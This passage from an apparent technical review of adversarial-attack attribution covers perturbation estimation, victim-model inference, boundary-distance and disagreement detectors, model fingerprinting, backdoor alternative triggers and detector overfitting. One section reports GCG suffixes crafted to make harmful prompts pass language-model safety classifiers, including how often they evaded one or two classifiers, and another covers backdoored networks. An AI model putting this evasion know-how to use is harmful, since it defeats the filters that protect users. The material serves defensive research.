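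Feature Attack makes the network's internal response to one image resemble its response to another. The Wasserstein attack measures a change by how far pixel intensity has to move across the image, so its perturbations look different from those in the training data.

The restoration rates are high partly because these attacks were easier to undo. Even the plain denoiser restored the original class far more often than it had for the familiar attacks. The last column tests more strictly whether the method recovered a signature, and its results vary much more. For the Wasserstein attack, CDD-RED removed the effect almost every time but recovered a working copy of the perturbation in just over a third of cases. When the attacker knew the denoiser and optimised against it, the restoration rate fell to 36.3%.

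The method must also handle inputs that nobody has attacked. It raised the classifier's overall accuracy from 63.1% to 89.1% on an equal mix of attacked images, clean images and images with random noise. Running it on a clean image by mistake is therefore unlikely to do much damage.

### Identifying the attack algorithm

Souri and colleagues could identify attacks far more reliably from the true perturbation than from the image alone, so they tried to close this gap by estimating the perturbation first. One network reconstructs the clean image, and subtracting this reconstruction from the input gives the estimated perturbation. A second network takes the input and this estimate, and classifies the input as clean or as the result of one of five attacks.

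The researchers trained both networks together. The reconstruction had to stay close to the original, both in its pixels and in the features extracted by another network, and preserve the classifier's original output. The difference also had to help the second network identify the attack. On CIFAR-10, this method reached 94.2% accuracy, as high as using the true perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of larger images in 200 classes, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 85.5%, compared with 95.7% for the true perturbation.

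Souri and colleagues' estimate may contain more than a copy of the perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, the second network recognised DeepFool 75.3% of the time from the estimate and 64.0% from the true perturbation. Because the two networks were trained together, the first could have learned to exaggerate whatever helps the second. Such exaggeration would help identify the attack but mislead an analyst who took the estimate to show exactly what the attacker changed.

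Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, used pixel statistics instead of estimating the perturbation. For each colour channel, they tabulated how often each pair of values appeared in neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the counts lie near the table's diagonal. A perturbation makes neighbours less alike and spreads the counts away from the diagonal. A network then classified the image from six such tables, one for horizontal and one for vertical neighbours in each of the three colour channels.

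The tests used FGSM and PGD attacks on two ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. The method based on pixel statistics was best at distinguishing clean, FGSM and PGD images, with a mean average precision (a score with a maximum of 1) of 0.978, compared with 0.919 for a network given the image itself. But it was worse at identifying which network the attacker had used, scoring 0.865 against 0.925. For the weakest FGSM attacks on VGG16, it misidentified the network as ResNet50 in about 75% of cases. The statistics evidently keep traces of the attack algorithm but lose some traces of the network.

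Goebel and colleagues also estimated the attack's settings. They trained a network on the smallest and largest values of each setting, then tested it on intermediate values as well. Each estimate was the average of the two training values, weighted by the network's confidence in each. For example, weights of 0.25 on step size 1 and 0.75 on step size 3 would give an estimate of 2.5. For PGD step sizes of 1, 2 or 3, the best method had a root-mean-square error of 0.535, clearly better than the 0.816 from always guessing 2. For step counts of 8, 12 or 16, the best error was 3.42, worse than the 3.27 from always guessing 12, so the method was no use for estimating that setting.

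*PRAT* (2023), short for "profiling adversarial attacks", covers a wider range of attacks. Its dataset has more than 180,000 images altered by 13 attacks, which are grouped into families such as gradient-based, decision-based and universal attacks.

*PRAT*'s classifier identified universal perturbations relatively easily because they leave visible patterns. The Boundary Attack was harder to identify than the other decision-based methods because its random walk leaves no consistent pattern. Most of the confusion was among DeepFool, NewtonFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which are all designed to find small changes. *PRAT* attributes the confusion to their perturbations being nearly imperceptible and specific to each image.

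### Inferring the victim model

An attack that uses a model's gradients also leaves traces of that model. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained 135 image classifiers covering five architectures, three filter sizes, three activation functions (the simple non-linear functions between layers) and three levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). They attacked these models with seven methods and trained a small network to infer the models' properties from the results.

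The table shows its average accuracy for the last three properties on CIFAR-10, with the architecture held fixed. Each property had three possible values, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Attack | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| PGD, L2 | 53.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% |
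| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| NES, which estimates gradients from queries | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square, L-infinity | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

When given the true perturbation, the network inferred these properties almost perfectly for the gradient attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack left as clear a trace as FGSM, but the trace was much harder to extract from the image. Given only the attacked image, the network did barely better than guessing on this attack. Accuracy was higher for stronger perturbations. For FGSM, accuracy from the image rose from 60.1% with changes of 4/255 per pixel value to 90.2% with changes of 16/255.

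For Square, however, better denoising would not help, because even the true perturbation reveals little. Square's random search uses the model only to decide which changes to keep, so it has no gradients to copy into the image.

The method worked poorly on unfamiliar types of attack unless they resembled the ones in training. A network trained on one L-infinity gradient attack did fairly well on other attacks of that kind, and the same was true among L2 attacks and among attacks that estimate gradients from queries. Training on a mixture of four attacks helped with all the others except Square.

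If an attacker crafted the attack on a substitute model, the traces point to the substitute. This can be valuable because the defender knows which model received the input but not which one the attacker used. Yao and colleagues found that the method was least reliable for attacks that transferred easily. Attacks transferred well between models that differed only in sparsity, and the method often confused those models. Attacks made on models with ReLU activations transferred less well to models with smoother activation functions, and the method rarely confused the two. Models with similar gradients produce similar perturbations, which helps attacks transfer and makes their source harder to identify.

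### New attacks on speech systems

Villalba and colleagues studied attacks on systems that recognise who is speaking. Their network reduced each recording to a signature of ten numbers. It classified recordings as clean or as one of eight known attacks with 90.2% accuracy. Its largest error was labelling 46.5% of L2 PGD attacks as L1 PGD attacks.

They then retrained it without any examples of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, and tested whether it could tell if two recordings contained the same attack. Their measure was the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. For the algorithm and norm together, the equal error rate was 12.6% when both recordings contained attacks it had been trained on and 41.5% when both contained attacks it hadn't.

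Accuracy also fell, to 5%, when the researchers applied their signatures to attacks on speech transcription software, and about half of the attacked recordings were classified as clean. Fitting a new classifier to the same signatures with 100 labelled examples raised accuracy to 50% across five classes (four attacks and "clean"). The signatures therefore still held useful information that the original decision rule could not use.

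A year later, members of the same group added a step that estimates the perturbation. *AdvEst* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) trained the signature network on true perturbations and gave it estimated ones at test time. This raised accuracy on known attacks from 92.2% to 96.3%. Training on the estimates as well gave only 90.8%, perhaps because their errors obscured what the network needed to learn. For pairs of new attacks, the equal error rate fell from 36.5% to 29.0%.

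Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the system could detect that an attack was new. When every recording contained an attack, the equal error rate was 9.1% with the estimation step and 21.4% without it. When they included clean recordings, the rates were 38.0% and 42.9%, evidently because new attacks were easy to mistake for clean speech. The 9.1% rate therefore applies only if another detector has already removed all the clean recordings, which make up most of what a real system receives.

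### Distance to the boundary as a signature

An analyst can also look for attacks without estimating the perturbation. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, where clean inputs rarely lie. In the linear example, the original input is 1.2 from the boundary. A perturbation 2% longer than necessary puts the altered input only 0.024 past the boundary. A search that moves 0.1 at a time changes the altered input's class in one step but needs 13 steps to change the original's.

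Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, built a detector on this difference. They first estimated the distance to the boundary for 100 CIFAR-10 images using CLEVER, a score computed from the model's gradients at points sampled around each image. The average score was 0.385 for clean images, 0.0005 for images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 0.274 for images altered by FGSM. FGSM takes one step of fixed size, so many of its images land well past the boundary.

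CLEVER took about 19 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, so Zhao and colleagues instead attack each incoming input with ordinary methods and count the steps until its class changes. They flag inputs that flip unusually quickly. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack, described earlier, does the same with a measured distance instead of a step count.

An attacker can weaken this signature by moving the input farther past the boundary. In the linear example, the original input is 1.2 from the boundary, so moving it equally far past the boundary takes a perturbation of length 2.4, twice the minimum. This evades the signature detector but makes the change more visible, so Zhao and colleagues combine that detector with one for large changes.

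Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, had earlier found a second way to catch the attacker who moves deeper. Their detector applies two tests:

1. It adds random noise to the image and measures how much the class probabilities change. A large change suggests that the image is only just past the boundary.
2. It attacks the image and counts the steps needed to change its class. A large number suggests that an attacker has pushed the image deep into the wrong class.

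Clean images usually pass both tests. Random noise rarely changes their class because few directions lead to an error, and a gradient search finds one of those directions within a few steps. When the researchers optimised ImageNet attacks to withstand the noise, the first test could no longer distinguish the attacked images from clean ones after about 100 steps, but the second test began to distinguish them at around the same point.

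Yu and colleagues therefore treat many steps as suspicious and Zhao and colleagues treat few steps as suspicious, partly because their detectors target different attackers. The first pushes an image far past the boundary, while the second stops soon after crossing it. The class that the search aims for also matters. Yu and colleagues found that the number of steps to a random class did not distinguish ordinary attacked images from clean ones. An image that has just crossed the boundary is usually closest to its old class, and a search for a random class misses this short route back. Zhao and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the 770-fold difference shrank to about fivefold when they measured the distance to the least likely class.

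A defender could flag both extremes, but doing so accurately is harder. When attackers optimised against both tests, Yu and colleagues detected at least 49% of attacks at a 20% false-positive rate, while earlier detectors caught none. If attacks are rare, nearly all alarms at that rate would be false.

An input's distance from the decision boundary can help show that it was attacked but gives little information about which attack was used, so it complements the traces discussed above. Carlini and Wagner's attack is hard to identify from the image because its perturbations are so small, but those small perturbations also leave the image very close to the boundary. FGSM leaves obvious traces, but its images lie at a less unusual distance. An attacker who shrinks the perturbation to hide the algorithm therefore makes the attack easier to detect by distance.

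### Disagreement between classifiers

An attack optimised against one classifier may leave another unaffected, so disagreement between the two can also serve as a signature. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on classifiers that detect harmful prompts to a language model. The attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose tokens for a suffix that makes a harmful prompt look safe to a particular classifier.

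Leong attacked a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa by adding 20-token suffixes to prompts. Of 100 attacked prompts, 49 had a harm score below 0.5, so the classifier let them through. A second classifier, Llama Guard, then scored the same prompts. A detector raised an alarm if the two classifiers' scores differed by more than they did for 95% of clean inputs.

It flagged 37 of the 49 optimised prompts (75.5%), but only 6 of 49 (12.2%) when Leong replaced the suffixes with random ones of the same length. The signal is therefore not just a reaction to meaningless text. The comparison somewhat favours the optimised suffixes, because Leong kept only the optimised prompts that the DeBERTa classifier had scored as safe and did not filter the random suffixes this way.

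The choice of second classifier mattered. The Text-Moderation model flagged 46 of the 49 prompts, and combining it with Llama Guard raised the total to 48. Adding a third classifier did not raise it further. Text-Moderation belongs to the same model family as the attacked classifier, so a second classifier did not need a very different architecture to be useful, at least among these four models.

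Disagreement may also help identify which classifier was attacked. Of the six pairs of classifiers, only the three that included the attacked one disagreed significantly more on optimised suffixes than on random ones. If one classifier disagrees with the others, which agree among themselves, the attacker probably optimised against it. An analyst can make this comparison without the original prompt, an estimate of the perturbation or any training on known attacks.

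The method depends on the attack fooling one classifier and not the other. Leong reports that an attacker with full access to two related classifiers got both scores below 0.5 for 11 of 20 prompts. Checking for disagreement also flagged only 1 of 50 prompts when both classifiers already scored the content as harmful. Those prompts would be blocked anyway, but an analyst tracing the attacker would have no sign that the suffix was an attack.

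## Why a minimal signature can fit only one attack variant

Reducing an attack to its smallest working change gives a compact signature, but that signature may recognise only that variant of the attack. Variants share a goal but differ in algorithm, norm, size, pattern or wording. A signature overfits if, at the same false-positive rate, it detects the variant it came from much more often than other variants.

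Suppose a signature's threshold is set so that it flags 1% of clean inputs, and it then catches 90 of 100 attacks of the variant it was derived from but 30 of 100 attacks of another. Comparing the two detection rates at different thresholds could hide this gap of 60 percentage points.

The second variant might be harder to detect. To find out, the defender can build a new signature from that variant and test it at the same false-positive rate. If the new signature catches 85 of the 100 attacks, the first signature missed many that a better one would have caught. If the new signature catches only 32, overfitting explains almost none of the gap.

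### The argument for overfitting

The argument that minimal signatures overfit has three premises:

1. Minimising a change removes everything that this flip, on this model, did not need.
2. A classifier usually has many distinct small changes that flip it.
3. An attacker can choose among them.

A signature based on one minimal change may therefore miss attacks that use another. Under the earlier rule, `a AND (b OR c)`, a signature that checks whether `a` was switched off misses an attacker who switches off only `b` and `c`. If the original attack switched off all three, its full record contained both routes, and reducing it to `a` removed the second.

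Reduction can also make a signature broader. A signature that requires all three features to be off misses an attacker who switches off only feature a, but the reduced signature catches that attacker. A minimal signature therefore overfits when other variants don't share the part that the reduction kept.

### Minimal changes on other models

If minimising a change leaves only what was needed to flip one model, the change should often fail on a different model. To test this, researchers measure transfer by computing a change on one model and applying it to another.

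The linear classifier from earlier sections has weights (4, 3, 0) and scores its input at 6. The smallest L2 change that flips it has length 1.2. Suppose a second classifier has weights (3, 4, 0) and also scores the input at 6. The same change lowers the second score by only 5.76, so the second classifier's decision doesn't change. To flip both classifiers, a change in the same direction has to be slightly longer than 1.25, about 4% above the minimum for the first.

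Attackers can lengthen a change in this way by raising the confidence parameter in Carlini and Wagner's attack, which sets how far the target class's score must exceed every other score. As this parameter rose from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial examples that also fooled a second network increased, then levelled off near 100%. *TREND* (2020) reports that DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack at zero confidence transferred less well than PGD because they tailored their changes to one network. Raising the confidence parameter to 30 improved transfer but made the changes larger. *TREND* left DeepFool out of its later transfer tests because adding confidence would defeat the purpose of an attack that looks for the smallest change.

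By 2018, researchers who wanted attacks to transfer to other models were avoiding minimal ones. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) calls the advantage of high-confidence attacks "widely acknowledged", and its own attacks use the full permitted input change to make the classifier as confident as possible in its wrong answer.

Confidence only partly explains how well an attack transfers. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet networks, found that raising the confidence parameter improved the transfer of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack only slightly, and that the attack still transferred less well than iterative FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign step within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Iterative FGSM transferred better with a higher limit and usually with fewer steps, perhaps because each extra step fits the change more closely to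 the network that supplies the gradients. Attacks also transferred more easily between networks of the same design but different depths, so a change can be specific to a family of models instead of a single one.

Other evidence suggests that perturbations have more in common than their poor transfer implies. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered training images so that a network assigned them to chosen classes, then labelled the images with those classes. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained features that help to predict the class. But the attacks used a fixed budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this predictive information a minimum-norm attack would keep.

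The two findings are compatible because a change can transfer poorly when it is too small, even if its direction would work on many models. For example, both linear classifiers above rely on the same two features, and the change fails on the second only because it is too small. A signature that records the direction could therefore cover more models than one that records the exact change.

Transfer between models is also an indirect test of overfitting, because a defender usually compares different attacks on one model. Transfer matters more directly when a defender builds a signature on a substitute model or keeps an old signature after retraining the model.

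### Model fingerprints

Some developers want changes that work on only one model. If a company suspects that someone has stolen its classifier, it can send slightly altered inputs to the suspect model and check whether the answers match those of the original. These inputs are called model fingerprints, which are different from the fingerprints of attack algorithms described earlier. With a good model fingerprint, the answers still match after a thief modifies the stolen copy, but they don't match on models trained independently.

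The two requirements conflict. Suppose a thief's fine-tuning raises the first linear classifier's score on the original input from 6 to 6.1 without changing its weights. The stolen copy then flips at a change of length 1.22, and the independent classifier with weights (3, 4, 0) flips at 1.25. A change of length 1.2 fails to flip the stolen copy, while one of length 1.3 also flips the independent classifier, which would lead to a false accusation against its developer. Only lengths between 1.22 and 1.25 classify both models correctly as stolen or independent.

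Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, derived such a range for real networks. They find a minimal change with Carlini and Wagner's attack, then multiply it by a stretch factor t that satisfies

1 + 2e / (g·d) < t < m / (2L·d)

Here d is the length of the minimal change and g is how steeply the protected model's margin changes at the boundary. The left side covers stolen copies. Stretching the change by a factor of t moves the input past the boundary and gives the wrong class a lead of about g·d·(t − 1). If a thief's modifications can shift any class score by up to e, they can reduce this lead by up to 2e, so the lead must be larger than 2e.

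The right side applies to independent models. Their margin in favour of the correct class is at least m to begin with, and L limits how fast their scores change with distance. The stretched change has length t·d, so it can reduce their margin by at most 2L·t·d, which has to stay below m.

Yang and colleagues estimated e, m and L from six modified copies and six independent models. No candidate satisfied both conditions with cautious estimates of m and L, but 56 did with median values. On CIFAR-10, these fingerprints distinguished 120 modified copies from 120 independent models with an AUC of 0.957. IPGuard, an earlier method that uses inputs near the boundary, had an AUC of 0.715.

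The AUC was 0.979 for fine-tuned copies but only 0.756 for copies made by distillation, in which a thief trains a new network to imitate the original's answers. The fingerprints depend on where the decision boundary is, and a new network can reproduce most of the original's answers with its boundary in different places.

*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places fingerprints near the point where all the classes meet. With ten classes, for example, the protected model might assign 20% probability to the chosen class and about 9% to each of the others, which gives the chosen class a clear lead while keeping the input close to every boundary. Each fingerprint also includes several slightly altered copies that should receive different answers from the protected model.

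On CIFAR-10, the method had an AUC of 0.929 at detecting stolen copies modified by adversarial training. An earlier method, ADV-TRA, had an AUC of 0.025 on the same task, so its fingerprints almost always matched independent models better than they matched the stolen copies.

These results support the first premise, but they probably overstate how specific a typical minimal change is. Yang and colleagues start from images that the protected model classifies with high confidence, and discard candidates that fail their conditions. Geng and colleagues keep the fingerprints that best separate copies from independent models. An attacker's change isn't selected this way. Still, a minimal change ends right beside the boundary, and fine-tuning can move the boundary past it, so a defender who updates a model should recheck its minimal signatures.

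### Other changes that flip the same model

Two earlier results support the second premise. The tree ensembles had a median of 19 equally small changes per prediction, and five runs of one algorithm produced five universal perturbations almost at right angles to each other. A study of backdoors tests the premise in a setting where defenders often treat one trigger as if it were the only one.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that a backdoored model responds to many patterns besides the one the attacker planted. They trained backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, then looked for alternatives in three steps:

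1. They recorded a late layer's activations for clean images and for the same images with the trigger.
2. They subtracted the clean average from the triggered average to get a "backdoor direction".
3. They altered each clean image with gradient steps that raised the target class's probability and also moved the activations along this direction, while keeping every pixel change within a limit.

To test the direction, researchers added it directly to the activations of 100 clean images. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the shift was 60% as large as the trigger's, and to nearly 100% when it was equally large.

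Next, they applied defences that suppress the original trigger and repeated the search. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate the internal attention of a clean network. The table shows how often each kind of change produced the target class on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10%.

| Planted trigger | Original after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Original after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
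|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Different pattern for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues say that alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after defences, but none of these results reaches that figure. Success rates were higher in some of their other experiments. For example, after they fine-tuned a network with the white-square backdoor on its alternative triggers, using the correct labels, a new search still succeeded on 97.2% of images.

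### Backdoor paths or ordinary adversarial examples

These alternatives may have little to do with the backdoor. Ordinary networks have adversarial examples for most target classes, and backdoor defences are not designed to remove them. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack reached randomly chosen target classes every time, with an average change of 0.013, or about 3/255 per pixel value. Abad and colleagues allowed larger changes, of 8/255 to 32/255, in their main tests.

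A plain targeted PGD attack, which ignores the backdoor direction, worked about as well in many settings. At 8/255, it reached the target class on 98.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the white-square backdoor. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish a backdoor path from an ordinary adversarial one, and propose using the backdoor direction to do so. Their attack followed this direction more closely than PGD did, but its objective rewards doing so. The result shows that such a path exists, but not that the backdoor created it.

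Their definition of the "backdoor region" adds to the difficulty. As they interpret the results, the region contains every set of activations that the network assigns to the target class. It therefore includes the activations of genuine members of that class and of any successful targeted attack, whatever route the attack takes.

Abad and colleagues show that the planted triggers have almost no effect on clean networks, but they don't report how often their search succeeds as a targeted attack on a clean network of the same design. Without this control, the backdoor may not be needed to explain the alternative triggers, because the search might succeed equally often on a clean network.

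In their experiments, untargeted PGD rarely ended in the backdoor's target class, and did so only 1% of the time for the warping trigger on CIFAR-10. The choice of norm may partly explain this, even if the backdoor is nearby. A white square changes few pixels but can change each of them greatly, so it is small under L0 but large under L-infinity. An attack that limits the largest change to any pixel is therefore unlikely to find it.

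The alternatives are also specific to each image, unlike a white square, which an attacker can stamp on any image. Abad and colleagues leave the search for universal alternatives to future work. An attacker using the current method would need access to the model, or a good substitute, and would have to compute a new alternative for every input.

The second premise holds whether or not the alternatives use the backdoor. Either way, they flip the same model to the same class, and a filter that looks for the planted square would miss them. The distinction matters more for repair, because if the alternatives are ordinary adversarial examples, a defence may have removed the backdoor completely and left the network no more vulnerable than a clean one.

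### Detectors that meet another attack

The most direct way to measure overfitting is to build a detector from one attack and test it on others. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) attached a small detector network to an inner layer of an image classifier and trained it to separate clean images from images altered by a single attack. The attacks were FGSM and the L-infinity and L2 versions of both iterative FGSM and DeepFool.

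The table shows results for ten ImageNet classes. Each score is the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative, L-infinity | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
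| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The detector trained on iterative L2 attacks clearly overfitted. Its accuracy fell from 90% on its own attack to 61% on the iterative L-infinity attack, which another detector recognised with 87% accuracy. Accuracy here is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of clean images passed. Both tests use the same clean images, so the share of attacks caught must have fallen by twice the 29-point drop in accuracy, or 58 percentage points.

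The DeepFool rows fit the argument less well. DeepFool looks for small changes, so detectors trained on it should overfit most, yet here they had at least 81% accuracy on every attack. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks, while those trained on iterative attacks did fairly well on DeepFool.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The classifiers had different designs, and for ImageNet the researchers capped DeepFool's changes to keep them from becoming visible. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool detectors also read a later layer of the classifier than the other detectors did, so the choice of layer, as well as the attack type, may have contributed to the poor results.

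Perturbation size had a more consistent effect. On both datasets, detectors trained on small perturbations worked well on larger ones from the same attack, but detectors trained on large perturbations often missed small ones. This is a reason to train detectors on minimal attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes another early detector that missed perturbations smaller than those it was trained on. After training on FGSM, which changes nearly all pixels, that detector also failed to recognise JSMA, which changes a few.

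A detector can also fail because its training went badly. Metzen and colleagues trained one on the weakest iterative L2 attack for ImageNet, and it did no better than guessing. A detector trained on a stronger version of the attack recognised the weak one with 78% accuracy, so the weak attack did leave a detectable pattern that the first detector had failed to learn.

The researchers' explanation for the successes bears on the third premise: a network may have many adversarial changes near each image, but an attack algorithm selects among them consistently, so a detector can learn to recognise the kind it selects. This helps only while attackers keep to the same algorithm. When the researchers let an attacker optimise against both the detector and the classifier, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance and the classifier's fell below 30%.

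### Attacks that are hard for any detector

A detector can catch some attacks far more often than others even if it never learned from an attack. *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2024) tested MagNet, which learns to reconstruct clean images and flags any input it reconstructs badly. At a false-positive rate of about 2%, MagNet caught 99% of PGD examples, 21% of Boundary Attack examples and 3% of DeepFool examples. Overfitting to one attack variant can't explain these differences, because MagNet learns only from clean images.

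Perturbation size may explain much of the difference in detection rates. Two PGD images that Puccetti and colleagues list had perturbations with L2 sizes of 2.3 and 4.1, compared with 0.2 for a HopSkipJump image. They did not match perturbation sizes across attacks, so the detection rates don't show which algorithm is harder to detect at a given size.

Researchers hoped to sort 12 attacks into groups so that a defender could test one attack from each. They generated 22,200 altered CIFAR-10 images for each of two networks and described every perturbation with 12 measures of size and image quality. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which both follow the decision boundary, were the only pair that clearly belonged together on both networks. FGSM and its iterative version matched well on one network and only partly on the other. A defender therefore can't rely on these measures to predict which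 other attacks a signature will catch.

### A verifier trained on one norm

Vashagh and Razavi-Far give a more recent example that includes adaptive attacks and keeps the false-positive rate nearly fixed. Their verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give attacked images their original labels. At test time, the system rejects an input if the verifier assigns the classifier's answer a probability below a threshold. Each class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images.

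The only attacks used to train the verifier were PGD attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The researchers tested it with four attacks designed to fool both networks at once. The table shows the share of successful attacks that the verifier accepted.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD, L-infinity | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
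| AutoAttack followed by PGD, L-infinity | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner style, L2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the verifier caught about 43% of PGD attacks but only 4% of L2 attacks. It also rejected 5.6% of clean images, so it was less likely to reject an L2 attack than a clean image.

The results for the three L-infinity attacks are almost identical, but this is limited evidence that the verifier handles unfamiliar attacks. All three use gradients and have the same size limit, and one finishes with PGD.

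The "signatures" in this system are patterns of internal activations. For each class, the researchers selected up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine members from attacks aimed at that class, and recorded their typical values. They used these patterns only in training, to steer the generated attacks towards images whose activations resemble those of genuine members.

Removing this guidance improved detection of L-infinity attacks. The share of PGD attacks that the verifier accepted fell from 57.2% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.4% to 53.2% on house numbers, in a slightly different set of runs. One possible reason is that the verifier learned less from attacks that also had to match a signature, since these were less able to exploit its weaknesses. The guidance did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

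The verifier accepted about 95% of L2 attacks with or without the guidance, so the guidance doesn't explain that failure. Training against attacks on the verifier itself mattered far more than the signatures. Without that training, the verifier accepted 99.8% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

The L2 attacks were allowed to be larger than the L-infinity attacks used to train the verifier, so overfitting to the L-infinity norm may not fully explain its results on them. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the full 8/255, the L2 size is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The L2 attacks could be as large as 3.0, which is 72% larger than the largest perturbation in the verifier's training. The same calculation applies to the house-number photographs, which are the same size as CIFAR-10 images.

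STL-10 photographs are normally 96 by 96 pixels, with 27,648 values. At that size, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 5.2, so an L2 limit of 3.0 is well below the largest change in training. The verifier caught more L2 attacks than L-infinity attacks on this dataset, as one would expect if the size of the change mattered more than the norm. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't state the image size they used, but the system took nearly four times as long per image as on CIFAR-10, which suggests larger inputs.

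A test on CIFAR-10 with L2 attacks no larger than 1.74 would help separate the effect of the norm from the effect of attack size. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran a PGD attack under L2, but with the same limit of 3.0.

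## Building signatures that cover more variants

Network defenders faced this problem years before researchers studied it in neural networks. An attacker who finds a bug in a server can exploit it with many different messages, so a signature copied from one message may miss the others. *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) proposes signatures that describe the bug instead of a particular message.

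### Signatures of an exploit and of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, and an exploit is an input that triggers it. Brumley and colleagues describe a program that accepts requests starting with "g" or "G", skips any spaces, and copies the web address that follows into a buffer that holds four characters. The request "g /AAAA" has a five-character address, which overflows the buffer. An exploit signature might match "/AAAA", which an attacker can evade by using other letters. The vulnerability signature is "g" or "G", then any number of spaces, then at least five characters that aren't spaces, so it matches the overflow whatever letters the attacker uses.

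Formally, a vulnerability consists of a program P and a condition c that identifies unsafe behaviour, such as writing outside the reserved space. A perfect signature matches exactly the set

{x : running P on x satisfies c}

Checking whether an input belongs to this set can be slow. A signature that contains the relevant parts of the program gives an exact answer, but the check may never finish if the program has loops. Checking a list of logical constraints always finishes, but the list can only cover a fixed number of repetitions of each loop. A regular expression (a text pattern like the one above) is the fastest to check and the least accurate, because it can't verify a checksum, for example. When they couldn't avoid both kinds of error, Brumley and colleagues preferred missing some exploits to blocking harmless requests.

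Their method needs only one exploit, because it analyses the code that the exploit reaches. For a real web server, it produced a regular expression in just over a second. This signature seems to miss some variants, although they say it catches every one. The bug affects requests that begin with "get" or "head", but the signature matches only "get", the word in the sample. It also requires slashes where the sample had them. The analysis had followed only the sample's path through the program, and their method for covering several paths at once could not yet handle programs of this size. In 2009, Caballero, Liang and colleagues widened the coverage by exploring many paths to the same bug.

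### Learning from several samples

A defender without access to the program can compare several samples of the attack. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) did this for worms that change their contents each time they copy themselves to another computer. Most of a worm can vary, but some parts have to stay the same for the exploit to work. These include protocol keywords that lead the server to the faulty code and an address that redirects it to the attacker's code. The paper surveyed more than fifteen vulnerabilities, and nearly all required some fixed content.

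The table shows how four kinds of signature performed on an exploit of the Apache web server. Each caught every copy of the worm.

| Signature | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Longest sequence that all samples share | 92.5% |
| Best single shared sequence | 0.008% |
| All shared sequences, in any order | 0.0024% |
| All shared sequences, in a fixed order | 0.0008% |

The longest shared sequence was "HTTP/1.1" and a line break, which most ordinary web requests also contain. The best single sequence was two bytes of the address. Requiring all the shared parts made the signature more specific, and it still matched every copy.

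Polygraph needed at least three samples. Signatures built from two missed every new copy, because they included sequences that the two samples shared by chance. If each sample contains 900 random bytes, two samples share about 12 two-byte sequences by chance, and a new copy will almost never contain all 12. Three samples share only about 0.17 such sequences on average.

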